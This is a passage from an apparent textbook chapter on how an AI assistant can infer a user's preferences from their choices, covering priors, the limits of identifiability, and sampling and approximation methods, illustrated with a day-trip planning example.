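Even a uniform prior, which gives every hypothesis the same probability, depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If art lovers are one of three types of user, they get a probability of 1/3. Splitting them into painting lovers and sculpture lovers makes four types, which raises their total probability to 1/2.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. Suppose the user either likes or doesn't like each of the 20 topics in De Peuter and Kaski's city. A uniform prior over the roughly one million possible profiles implies a 99 per cent chance that the user likes between 5 and 15 topics. The probability that the user likes exactly one is about 1 in 52,000. A designer who chose this prior to avoid making assumptions has in effect ruled out a traveller interested only in trains.

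The assistant can instead learn a prior from other people. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early method that trains on many related tasks. The method looks for a starting reward function that predicts further demonstrations of a new task well after being quickly adjusted to a few of them.

If 99 of every 100 past users were savers, then odds of 1 to 99 are accurate, and they help 99 users from the first step. The hundredth user has to make seven unmistakable choices before the assistant recognises their preference. Average performance can look excellent while the same small group gets poor help every time. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a more extreme result for recommender systems that learn from everybody's ratings together. When a majority and a minority have entirely separate tastes and the system explores little, then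 under certain conditions every majority user gets their favourite item, while minority users get popular items that they don't like.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds two safeguards to a population prior built from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to past users. The first is a broad component that reserves some probability for people unlike any past user, which keeps the prior from being near zero for an unusual user's preferences. The second is a gate that lets the system use the population prior to choose its questions only while that prior predicts past users' choices better than a method that learns about each user separately. The gate helps unusual users less because it tests how well the prior works for past users, not how well it fits the present one.

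A prior can also come from the state of the world when the assistant arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Alice asks a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she has probably been avoiding it. To turn this into a likelihood, the assistant adds up every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

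P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

Each past is a sequence of states and actions, and a softmax user model gives its probability. Shah and colleagues calculated only the single best-fitting θ, because sampling from the full posterior was slow and noisy. They combined this θ with the reward the robot had been given.

They tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, it had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and harvested more. In a third, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice was happy to use up batteries to keep the train going, and did the same. Methods that simply penalised changes to the surroundings left the apples on the trees, and let the train stop when nobody had told the robot to keep it running.

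The method fails when the present state reflects something other than Alice's wishes. In one test the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. A uniform prior over Alice's starting position fixed this, because from some positions she would have had to go around the vase. The robot must also assume how long she has been acting. Two collected apples suggest that she wants apples if she has taken only a few steps, but that she hardly cares about them if she has taken 100. The inferred θ also tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with any request for a change. And the method misses preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's effort, such as the preference for air with oxygen in it.

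In the day trip, an assistant that joins halfway finds ten sights already on the list. If nine are free, the user may be a saver. If none is a gallery, the user may dislike art or may not have considered galleries yet. If the assistant later receives the record of how the user built the list, it should replace its inference from the list with one from the record, because combining the two would count the same evidence twice.

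### A limit on what one choice can show

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in some tasks no single choice can overturn a strong prior, however reliable the user is. The prior therefore matters more in those tasks.

In their block-building example, two blocks are already stacked. The user places a block, and then the assistant places the last one. The user may want a squat shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one beside it and one on top, placed in either order. Let b be the assistant's prior probability that the user wants the squat shape.

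Suppose the user does want it, and puts a block at the side. A perfectly reliable user who wants the squat shape always does this. One who wants the tall shape does it half the time, because both orders are equally good. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(squat | side) = b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

The likelihood ratio can never exceed 2, so when the prior probability b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below 1/2. This limit is the inference ceiling. The posterior is even lower if the assistant assumes a less reliable user, because someone who wants the squat shape would then sometimes misplace the block.

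At b = 0.2, for example, a user who wants the squat shape gets the wrong one whichever move they make. A block at the side raises the probability of the squat shape only to 1/3, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. A block on top rules out the squat shape, and the assistant finishes the tall one.

The same thing happens whenever every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal. If k actions are best for the true goal and m for the rival, the ceiling is

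m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b))

When the two sets are the same, k equals m and the choice leaves the prior unchanged.

Knowing a person's bias can help overcome such limits, as it did with the short-sighted driver. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person avoids a hole whatever their preferences, while an optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward.

The ceiling limits what one choice can show, but evidence from several choices still adds up. A day tripper who removes an unwanted garden gives the assistant another observation, whereas the block game ends after each player makes one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also leave out unusual moves, such as putting a block far away from the stack, because these are extremely unlikely under both goals. They note that an assistant that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. A real user who could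 foresee the wrong shape might make such a move. If the prior is accurate, finishing the tall shape is the better bet on average, but the user has no way to tell the assistant that this time is an exception.

### Reading choices as signals

The remedy that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose is to interpret the user's action as a deliberate message. It takes three steps of reasoning:

1. Imagine a *literal assistant*, which interprets each action as if the user were working alone and then responds, with occasional errors.
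2. Imagine a *signalling user*, who foresees that response and picks the action that will lead to the best result.
3. Interpret the real user's action as coming from this signalling user.

This calculation uses b = 0.2 and, for the literal assistant, β = 1. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one. If the user starts at the side, the literal assistant also places its block at the side with probability 0.34. If the user starts on top, it adds another block on top with probability 0.12. A user who wants the squat shape therefore expects 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. A user who wants the tall shape expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top.

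The two users now have different best moves. A perfectly reliable signalling user goes to the side for the squat shape and to the top for the tall one, so an assistant that reads the move as a signal becomes certain of the goal. This works for any b between 0 and 1.

The difference between the two moves comes from the literal assistant's occasional errors. With b below 1/3 and a literal assistant that never erred, both moves would earn each user the same score, so the user could not signal a preference by choosing between them. As the assistant's errors become rarer, the advantage of the right move shrinks exponentially, and the user must choose more and more reliably to act on it.

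The method can identify the goal in one step only if every goal has at least one best signalling action that no other goal shares. For the pair to do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start, signalling must also involve no loss. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm that checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of user and assistant actions. The day trip fails the first condition because there are about a million taste profiles and only 100 sights to add or remove. The office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails the second because the person has to give up 0.02 to send the signal.

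They tested the method by calculation in the block-building game, with no human participants. As the user's assumed reliability rose, the literal assistant's posterior levelled off at the ceiling over a range of priors, while the signal-reading assistant's approached 1. This confirms the algebra but gives no evidence that people would signal this way.

The table shows the proportion of users who get the shape they want, assuming that b = 0.2 is accurate and users make no errors.

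| | Users who signal | Users who don't signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reads signals | 100% | 60% |
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |

The 60 per cent comes from users who want the tall shape and start at the side half the time, without knowing that this now means "squat". In this example, reading signals helps only if more than half of the users who want the tall shape know the convention. At b = 0.01, about 98 per cent of them would have to know it.

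Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the order of these four results holds in any game where user and assistant share the same payoff. By definition, each assistant responds as well as possible to the kind of user it expects, and a signalling user does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does. So taking a signalling user literally is never worse than reading signals into the actions of someone who isn't sending any.

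They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or carrying a penalty. The experimenters told some of them that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus from the learner's score. Even with these would-be teachers, the signal-reading model identified the safe colours no better than the literal one. One reason is that people differed, and the signalling model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this variation lowered the signal-reading model's accuracy to 90 per cent, so it explains only part of the poor result. Modelling people as partly literal and partly signalling predicted their behaviour much better but did not improve the inferences.

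Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that an assistant that reads signals responds more to the user's actions, whether or not its model of the user is accurate, and so gives the user more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where anyone who learns the convention can get either shape, while the literal assistant builds the tall one whatever the user does. But the table measures results for users as they are, and those who have not learned the convention do worse with the assistant that reads signals. The case for reading signals is therefore stronger when the same person uses the assistant repeatedly and has time to learn how it interprets their actions.

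### Preferences and errors that fit the same choices

So far the assistant has had a user model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it could infer without one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

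Suppose the user keeps adding galleries to the trip. All of these pairs predict it:

- The user loves galleries and plans well.
- The user hates galleries and reliably picks whatever they like least.
- The user has no preferences and adds galleries out of habit.
- The user wants nothing except to perform, at each moment, exactly the action they perform.

In general, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. If two pairs of planner and reward function predict the same choices in every situation, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so observing choices never changes the prior odds. The assistant has no safe option either, because whatever it does, its loss under at least one of the reward functions that fit would be at least half the worst possible loss.

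Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out absurd ones, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "no preferences, just these habits" adds almost nothing to that. A realistic account must add the size of each bias, including details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversed explanation, with opposite preferences and an opposite planner, is about as simple as the original because it adds little more than two minus signs. They prove the results about the absurd explanations for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and give qualitative arguments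 for this.

One of their examples involves no irrationality. Alice calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

Milder versions of the problem appear within ordinary user models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives a numerical example, adapted here to the day trip. A user picks galleries over gardens 60 per cent of the time. They may slightly prefer galleries and be paying full attention, or they may always prefer galleries but pay attention only one time in five and otherwise pick at random, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Even unlimited choices of this kind would not show which explanation is right.

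The user's beliefs cause a similar difficulty because an action value combines rewards, beliefs about what will happen next and the discount factor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods from economics and machine learning, explains that no amount of data can separate the three without further restrictions. So a traveller who misjudges the walking distance to a sight can look like one who dislikes it.

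A bias in how people learn from experience can also stay hidden, as in the proof by Biechy and colleagues mentioned earlier. A person who overlooks half of all good outcomes learns about a restaurant that is good 80 per cent of the time exactly as an attentive person learns about one that is good 40 per cent of the time. If every option is scaled down in the same way, an observer who sees only the person's actions never revises their estimate of the probability that the person is biased. In simulations, classifiers trained on up to 800 actions per person identified the biased users with 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance.

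### What a few assumptions can add

The impossibility result rules out inference without assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an assistant needs some too.

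Even a weak prior can rule out a lot. The proof in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) implies that the trade-off between β and the scale of the values also extends to their signs. If β could be negative, a user with β = −1 who hates galleries would be indistinguishable from a user with β = 1 who loves them. Assuming that people tend to choose what they want makes β positive, which rules out the first user.

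Assuming that the user follows the softmax rule also lets the assistant infer more from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a user who is still finding out which actions are best. If the assistant assumes only that this user will eventually do about as well as possible, it can learn their favourite action in each state but not how they rank the others. If it assumes softmax choice, it can also estimate how much worse the other actions are, because a softmax user makes small mistakes more often than large ones. According to the paper, real people don't fit this assumption well, since perfect softmax choice requires knowing every action value exactly.

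Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether such assumptions are enough in practice. They simulated short-sighted, overconfident and temptation-prone users who moved around small grids with rewards in unknown places. The researchers trained a neural network to infer how each user planned and what they wanted, assuming that a user plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they also assumed that the user is close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate perfect planners.

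With that head start, the inferred rewards were good enough to earn 86.4 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6 per cent without it. Yet the network without the head start was better at predicting behaviour. For perfectly rational users in new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, against 64 per cent for the network with it. It had learned a combination of planner and preferences that fitted the behaviour well but was useless as a guide to what the user wanted, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

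Knowing the users' true rewards in some of the tasks worked slightly better than assuming near-optimality, earning 89.5 per cent. Assuming a softmax user, without learning biases, earned 79.7 per cent. Learning the biases therefore helped, but the neural network was also an imprecise planner. With perfectly rational users, exact planning earned 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since someone may plan a holiday carefully and a lunch badly.

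In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that assumptions of this kind only move the difficulty. Assuming that a person has a utility function is already a claim about human values, and Spizzirri thinks it is false because values such as liberty and equality cannot be measured on a common scale. The objection applies more strongly to an assistant that advises on moral or political choices than to one that weighs an afternoon's enjoyment against the price of admission.

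An assistant may also not need to know all of θ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that some predictions about how people would behave in new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the data. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) keeps the full set of preference parameters that could explain the observed choices under some beliefs, instead of picking one. If every θ in that set recommends the same next sight, the assistant can suggest it without knowing which θ is true.

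More observation won't help when the remaining explanations predict the same behaviour but recommend different actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same record of behaviour, but action A is best under one and action B is best under the other. A rule that relies only on the record must choose A with the same probability under both hypotheses, and the same is true of B. The probabilities of choosing A and B add up to at most one, so the rule is wrong at least half the time under at least one hypothesis. A reliable statement from the user, an intervention, or a justified restriction on the hypotheses could settle which action is best.

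Biechy and colleagues simulated one such intervention, in which the assistant secretly makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite, keeps choosing it. The test separated the two kinds of user within 16 to 27 rounds. It cannot distinguish a person who overlooks half of all good outcomes from their attentive counterpart, since both register every failure. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

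Asking the user is gentler, but the answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

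## Keeping the inference feasible with very many options

The examples so far had at most six hypotheses and three sights, so a few lines of arithmetic gave the posterior. De Peuter and Kaski's city has 100 sights and about a million possible sets of interests. With this many possibilities, an assistant may be unable to compute the posterior before the user makes the next choice, even if it has a good prior and an accurate user model.

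### Where the cost comes from

The softmax rule takes a lot of computation to apply when the user has very many options. Its denominator is a sum over all of them, and each term contains an action value, which requires solving a planning problem. The assistant has to repeat all of this for every value of θ it considers.

Because the user adds or removes one sight at a time, the denominator has only about 100 terms. It would have 2¹⁰⁰ if the user picked a complete trip from a catalogue. The action values are still hard to compute, since the value of adding a gallery depends on the huge number of trips it could lead to. With 1,000 candidate values of θ, the assistant needs about 100,000 action values for every choice it observes. At a millisecond each, computing them would take 100 seconds, and the assistant needs a new set for the next choice because it starts from a new state.

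De Peuter and Kaski kept the inference feasible by limiting the user model's search over future actions. A complete search three steps deep would cover about a million sequences of actions for each θ. Their search also went at most three steps deep, but it followed only the most promising branches and stopped after 500 rounds. They also stored action values for reuse. Limiting the search caused no error in their simulations because the simulated users planned in the same way. With a real user, the search depth is one more assumption about how people plan.

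### Exact enumeration

With a short list of hypotheses, the assistant can compute the likelihood under each one. This is the best method when there is enough compute, because it adds no approximation error. In the trip example, a million interest profiles would require computing 100 million action values per choice. Adding ten possible levels of price tolerance would raise that to a billion.

Sometimes the structure of a task makes an enormous sum easy. Transport researchers face this problem with drivers, who choose among more routes than anyone could list. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, describe the usual solution, which works backwards from the destination:

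V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ_s′ exp(β · [r(s, s′) + V(s′)])

Here r(s, s′) is the reward for moving from one junction to the next, and V is zero at the destination. The probability of a whole route is then exp(β · [r(route) − V(start)]), the same value the assistant would get by summing over every route. For example, ten junctions in a row with two roads out of each give 1,024 routes, but the recursion needs only ten sums of two terms.

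The same method can handle a choice of many items by treating the selection as a path on which the user takes or skips each item in turn. If every sight had a fixed value and there were no time limit, 100 small sums would replace the sum over 2¹⁰⁰ trips. But in the day trip, whether another sight fits into 12 hours depends on the route through all the others, so the state has to record the whole list of chosen sights. There are then as many states as trips.

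Loops cause a different failure. Tran and colleagues report that the recursion doesn't converge for some parameter values. In the trip, for example, adding a sight and then removing it brings no net reward, so without discounting, a path can repeat that detour any number of times and keep the same weight. The sum over all paths is then infinite. Even when the recursion converges, the assistant has to solve it again for every θ. Tran and colleagues avoid this by solving for the parameters and the values V together in one optimisation, which was often about ten times faster on moderate-sized problems. But this method returns only the best-fitting θ, and the assistant needs the whole posterior to decide whether to act or ask.

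### Particle filters

A particle filter replaces the full list of hypotheses with a sample. The assistant draws, say, 1,000 values of θ from the prior and gives each the same weight. After each choice, it multiplies each value's weight by the likelihood of that choice given that value, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The amount of computation per choice stays fixed, and the assistant can keep the same sample throughout the task.

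However, fewer particles remain useful as choices accumulate. If each choice rules out half of the remaining candidates, only about one of 1,000 particles is left after ten choices. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. It is 1,000 when 1,000 particles have equal weights, but only about 4 when one particle has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally.

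*Resampling* draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights. This keeps the assistant from wasting computation on very unlikely candidates, but it only copies existing values. *Rejuvenation* then proposes changes to the copies, such as swapping an interest in gardens for one in architecture, and accepts or rejects each change according to how well the new value explains all the choices so far. This restores diversity but requires re-evaluating old choices.

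De Peuter and Kaski used 1,024 particles, each a possible user profile, and never refreshed them. In their prior, each topic interests the user with probability 0.3, independently of the others, so the chance that any of the particles has exactly the user's interests is below 2 per cent. This hardly matters early on, because the assistant can give useful advice based on a roughly similar profile. As choices accumulate, the weight moves to whichever profile in the sample fits best, and the posterior uncertainty falls even if that profile is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski saw signs of this in the later part of their simulations, where the posterior had low uncertainty but high error. The low uncertainty came partly from the fixed sample, so it was not a reliable measure of the posterior's accuracy.

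### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Instead of drawing all its candidates at the start, an assistant can search for good ones. In the simplest form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, it starts from some θ, proposes a small random change to θ′, and moves there with probability

min(1, P(θ′ | choices) / P(θ | choices))

The sampler always accepts a move to a more probable θ and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The denominator in Bayes' theorem cancels from the acceptance ratio, but the softmax denominators don't, because they change with θ. The action values must therefore be recomputed for every proposal, and a run may need thousands of proposals. Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, PolicyWalk, works this way.

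Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the calculation around. Getting from rewards to action values means solving a planning problem, but getting from action values to rewards takes only a subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

In the earlier example with two galleries, adding the first had an action value of 8, and the best action after it had a value of 4. Without discounting, the reward for the first gallery must be 8 − 4 = 4. Because rewards can be calculated from action values in this way, ValueWalk proposes action values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and uses the implied rewards only to evaluate the prior. Since the prior is over rewards, ValueWalk also includes a factor for the change of variables, though omitting it made little difference in practice.

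Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on small grids. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which adjusts for similarity between successive samples. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with ValueWalk's sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to make longer jumps.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, improved sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
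| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Its better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and computing rewards from values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods produced matching posteriors.

ValueWalk doesn't suit the trip well. It would need an action value for every possible list of sights, so the assistant would have to approximate these values with a formula or a neural network. ValueWalk also lets the reward of every action in every state vary freely, whereas about 20 parameters determine all the rewards in the trip. Most sets of action values it might propose would therefore imply rewards that no θ could produce.

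ValueWalk was also slow on tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. It took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. AVRIL is a *variational* method, which assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, such as a bell curve, and fits that shape to the data. But AVRIL uses a single estimate of the action values and does not account for the uncertainty in them. On the smallest grid, its posterior was so narrow that it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle. An assistant with such a posterior would act on its guesses when it should ask the user. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using the slow method during development to check how far a faster method's posterior is from the true one.

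When the user adds another sight, the posterior changes. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk are not designed to update after each choice, so the assistant has to run the sampler again, whereas a particle filter only adjusts its weights.

### Following the user's partial plans

The methods above mostly assume that the user has worked out the value of every option. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the user plans a few steps, carries them out, and then plans again. This assumption is plausible for people and saves the assistant a great deal of computation.

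Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, is a particle filter in which each particle contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. One particle might be "wants modern art, and will add the gallery by the river and then the one next door". It works as follows:

1. Draw goals from the prior.
2. For each particle whose plan has run out, or whose situation the plan didn't foresee, run a short search with a random limit on its length. The limit averages 38 states.
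3. Compare what each plan predicts with what the user did, and adjust the weights.
4. If the effective sample size falls below a quarter of the number of particles, resample. Optionally, rejuvenate by proposing goals close to the user's current state, or new plans from the point where the old one went wrong.

If the user adds the gallery by the river, the example particle already has a prediction for the next step and needs no new search.

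Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a method that computes softmax action values for every goal in advance and then applies Bayes' theorem exactly. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the observed actions, and its average time per step.

| Task | Goals | States | Partial plans | Action values in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
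| Keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Detecting network intruders | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

In the key and intruder tasks, the rival method did no better than guessing. Its action values were still wrong after 250,000 updates, so applying Bayes' theorem exactly did not help. When the researchers focused it on the states the observed users would visit, which a real assistant can't know, it identified every intruder's goal. In the small taxi task, where computing everything was easy, the rival method was faster and more accurate than the partial-plan method. The two programs ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so their times are only roughly comparable. In the intruder task, the partial-plan method examined about 13,000 states, compared with 250,000 for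 the rival method.

The intruder task has about as many states as the day trip, which is encouraging, but it has only 20 goals, and the experiment used ten particles per goal. At that rate, a million interest profiles would need ten million particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only finite sets of goals and that rejuvenation is hard to tune. They left rejuvenation out of the runs in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose θ is an entire house, train a neural network to predict the goal from the history instead of keeping a list of candidates.

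Accuracy also depends on whether the assumed search method resembles the user's. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the simulated users judged their progress by a cruder rule than the algorithm assumed. With five human participants, accuracy was 79 per cent in the gem task and 73 per cent in the block task.

### Sampling the alternatives

An assistant can also shorten the softmax denominator itself. The economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 how to estimate preferences from a sample of the options, while studying how people choose where to live. The analyst keeps the option that the person chose and adds a few of the others. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out the corrected probability:

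P(i | D, θ) = π(D | i) · exp(β · Q(i; θ)) / Σ_{j in D} π(D | j) · exp(β · Q(j; θ))

D is the sampled set, and π(D | j) is the probability that the analyst would draw D if the person chose j. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem and gives the probability that the person chose i, given that the choice was one of the options in D. The denominator over the full set cancels because, under the softmax rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

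If the analyst draws the extra options uniformly at random, π is the same for every j and also cancels. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, gives an example with ten options. The analyst keeps the chosen option and draws two of the other nine. There are 36 possible pairs, so π = 1/36 whichever option the person chose, and the analyst can use the ordinary softmax rule on the three options. If the analyst is more likely to draw some options than others, for example nearby sights because people are more likely to choose them, π differs between options and the correction has to stay in.

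In the trip example, comparing the chosen sight with nine sampled alternatives would require 10,000 action values per choice instead of 100,000. The saving is smaller if a single search gives the values of all the actions. The assistant should also draw one set of alternatives for each choice and use it for every θ. Otherwise a particle could gain weight merely because its alternatives were unattractive.

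Comparing the user's choice with only a few random alternatives gives the assistant less information. Suppose ten of the 100 sights are galleries, and the user adds one. An art lover values a gallery at 2 and everything else at 0, an indifferent user values everything equally, and β = 1. With all 100 options in the denominator, an art lover is 4.5 times as likely to make this choice as an indifferent user. With nine random alternatives, there is about a 41 per cent chance that none is a gallery, and the ratio is then still 4.5. It falls to 3.2 if one of them is a gallery and 2.5 if two are.

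Over many choices such variation averages out, and McFadden's result guarantees that the estimate approaches the true θ. But a day tripper may make only ten or twenty choices. Dekker and Bansal looked at the whole posterior when data are limited. They argue that random sampling with equal probabilities minimises the expected loss of information, while favouring likely options relies on a large number of choices. They also allow that some unequal schemes might lose even less, so "minimises" is too strong. They cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the options and preferably a quarter, and another study that got good results with 5 per cent. For 100 sights, these figures correspond to samples of between 5 and 25.

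### Near-duplicates

Even with an exact denominator, the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion if many of the options are practically the same. Suppose the user can add one gallery or any of nine nearly identical cafés. A gallery lover values the gallery at 2 and each café at 0, while an indifferent user values all ten equally. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives the gallery a probability of 0.45 for the gallery lover and 0.10 for the indifferent user. Seeing the user choose the gallery therefore multiplies the odds that they are a gallery lover rather than indifferent by about 4.5.

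If the nine cafés count as one option, a gallery lover picks the gallery with probability 0.88 and an indifferent user with probability 0.50, a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. Starting from even odds, the assistant would be 82 per cent sure that a user who picked the gallery was a gallery lover if the cafés were listed separately, and 64 per cent sure if they were combined. Picking a café favours the indifferent user by 1.6 to 1 when the cafés are separate and by 4.2 to 1 when they are combined. The assistant therefore learns more from a gallery choice and less from a café choice when the cafés are listed separately.

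The first calculation fits a user who weighed all ten places separately, and the second fits one who first decided between art and coffee. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with paths around an obstacle. When people could go left or right by equally long paths, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Under the softmax rule, only 23 per cent of them should have gone left, but 41 per cent did. This group had only 37 people, but the softmax prediction was clearly wrong for them.

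Bobu and colleagues' correction divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. In the terms used here,

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b sim(a, b)

where sim is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If the nine cafés are identical, each has its weight divided by 9, and together they count as one option. If any two cafés have a similarity of 0.5, each has its weight divided by 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so together they count as 1.8 options. Choosing the gallery then favours the gallery lover by about 2.3 to 1.

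The designer has to decide what makes two options similar. Two cafés may look identical in a database with only prices and opening hours, but quite different to someone who cares about the view. The correction can also make inferences worse when people do follow the softmax rule. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, each model gave better inferences when the simulated people chose according to it.

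They also tested the correction with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The arm's possible movements form a continuum, so any denominator has to be computed from a sample. They drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 movements, and checked how much the posterior varied between them. In a task where people steered the mug away from a laptop, the correction made the posterior from one demonstration more stable with samples of up to 100 movements, but made no difference with 300 or more. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary softmax rule was more stable, probably because a few unusual movements dominated the result. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so these results don't show which posterior was more accurate.

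*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that near-duplicates arise naturally in generated text, so an assistant that writes its suggestions with a language model is likely to produce them. They can cause trouble even if people compare only two texts at a time, so that each denominator has just two terms. The standard way of learning a reward from such comparisons resembles a vote in which a candidate scores a point for every rival it beats. Copies of a weak rival then raise the score of whatever beats it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-copies of existing answers can substantially change the learned reward. Weighting the comparisons can fix this, provided that people's preferences differ only slightly between similar texts.

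### When the assistant has the wrong option set

So far the assistant has known which options the user was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, plain packet that held more. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

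Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assistant's assumed set relates to the user's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the user. They leave out cases where the user picks something outside the assumed set, because the assistant can then see that its set is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

To measure the damage, they simulated a person who demonstrates one path across a grid with patches of lava. A robot infers from this path how much the person minds lava and delay, then plans its own path. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real option set, so negative regret means that the error helped.

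| Class | Assistant's assumed set | Best option available to the user? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | omits some of the user's options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | contains all the user's options and others | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | omits some and adds others | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | contains all the user's options and others | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | omits some and adds others | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the error often left the robot's path unchanged. B3 was usually harmless too, but one of its 24 cases had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of its average.

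The serious errors happen when the user's choice is the worst option in the assistant's set. Suppose an art lover notices only a garden and a shopping arcade, and adds the garden. The arcade isn't in the assistant's database, so the assistant treats the choice as one between the garden and three galleries. If a favourite type of sight has a value of 2, all other types have a value of 0, and β = 1, the choice favours a park lover over an art lover by about 16 to 1, even though the user had noticed nothing better than the garden.

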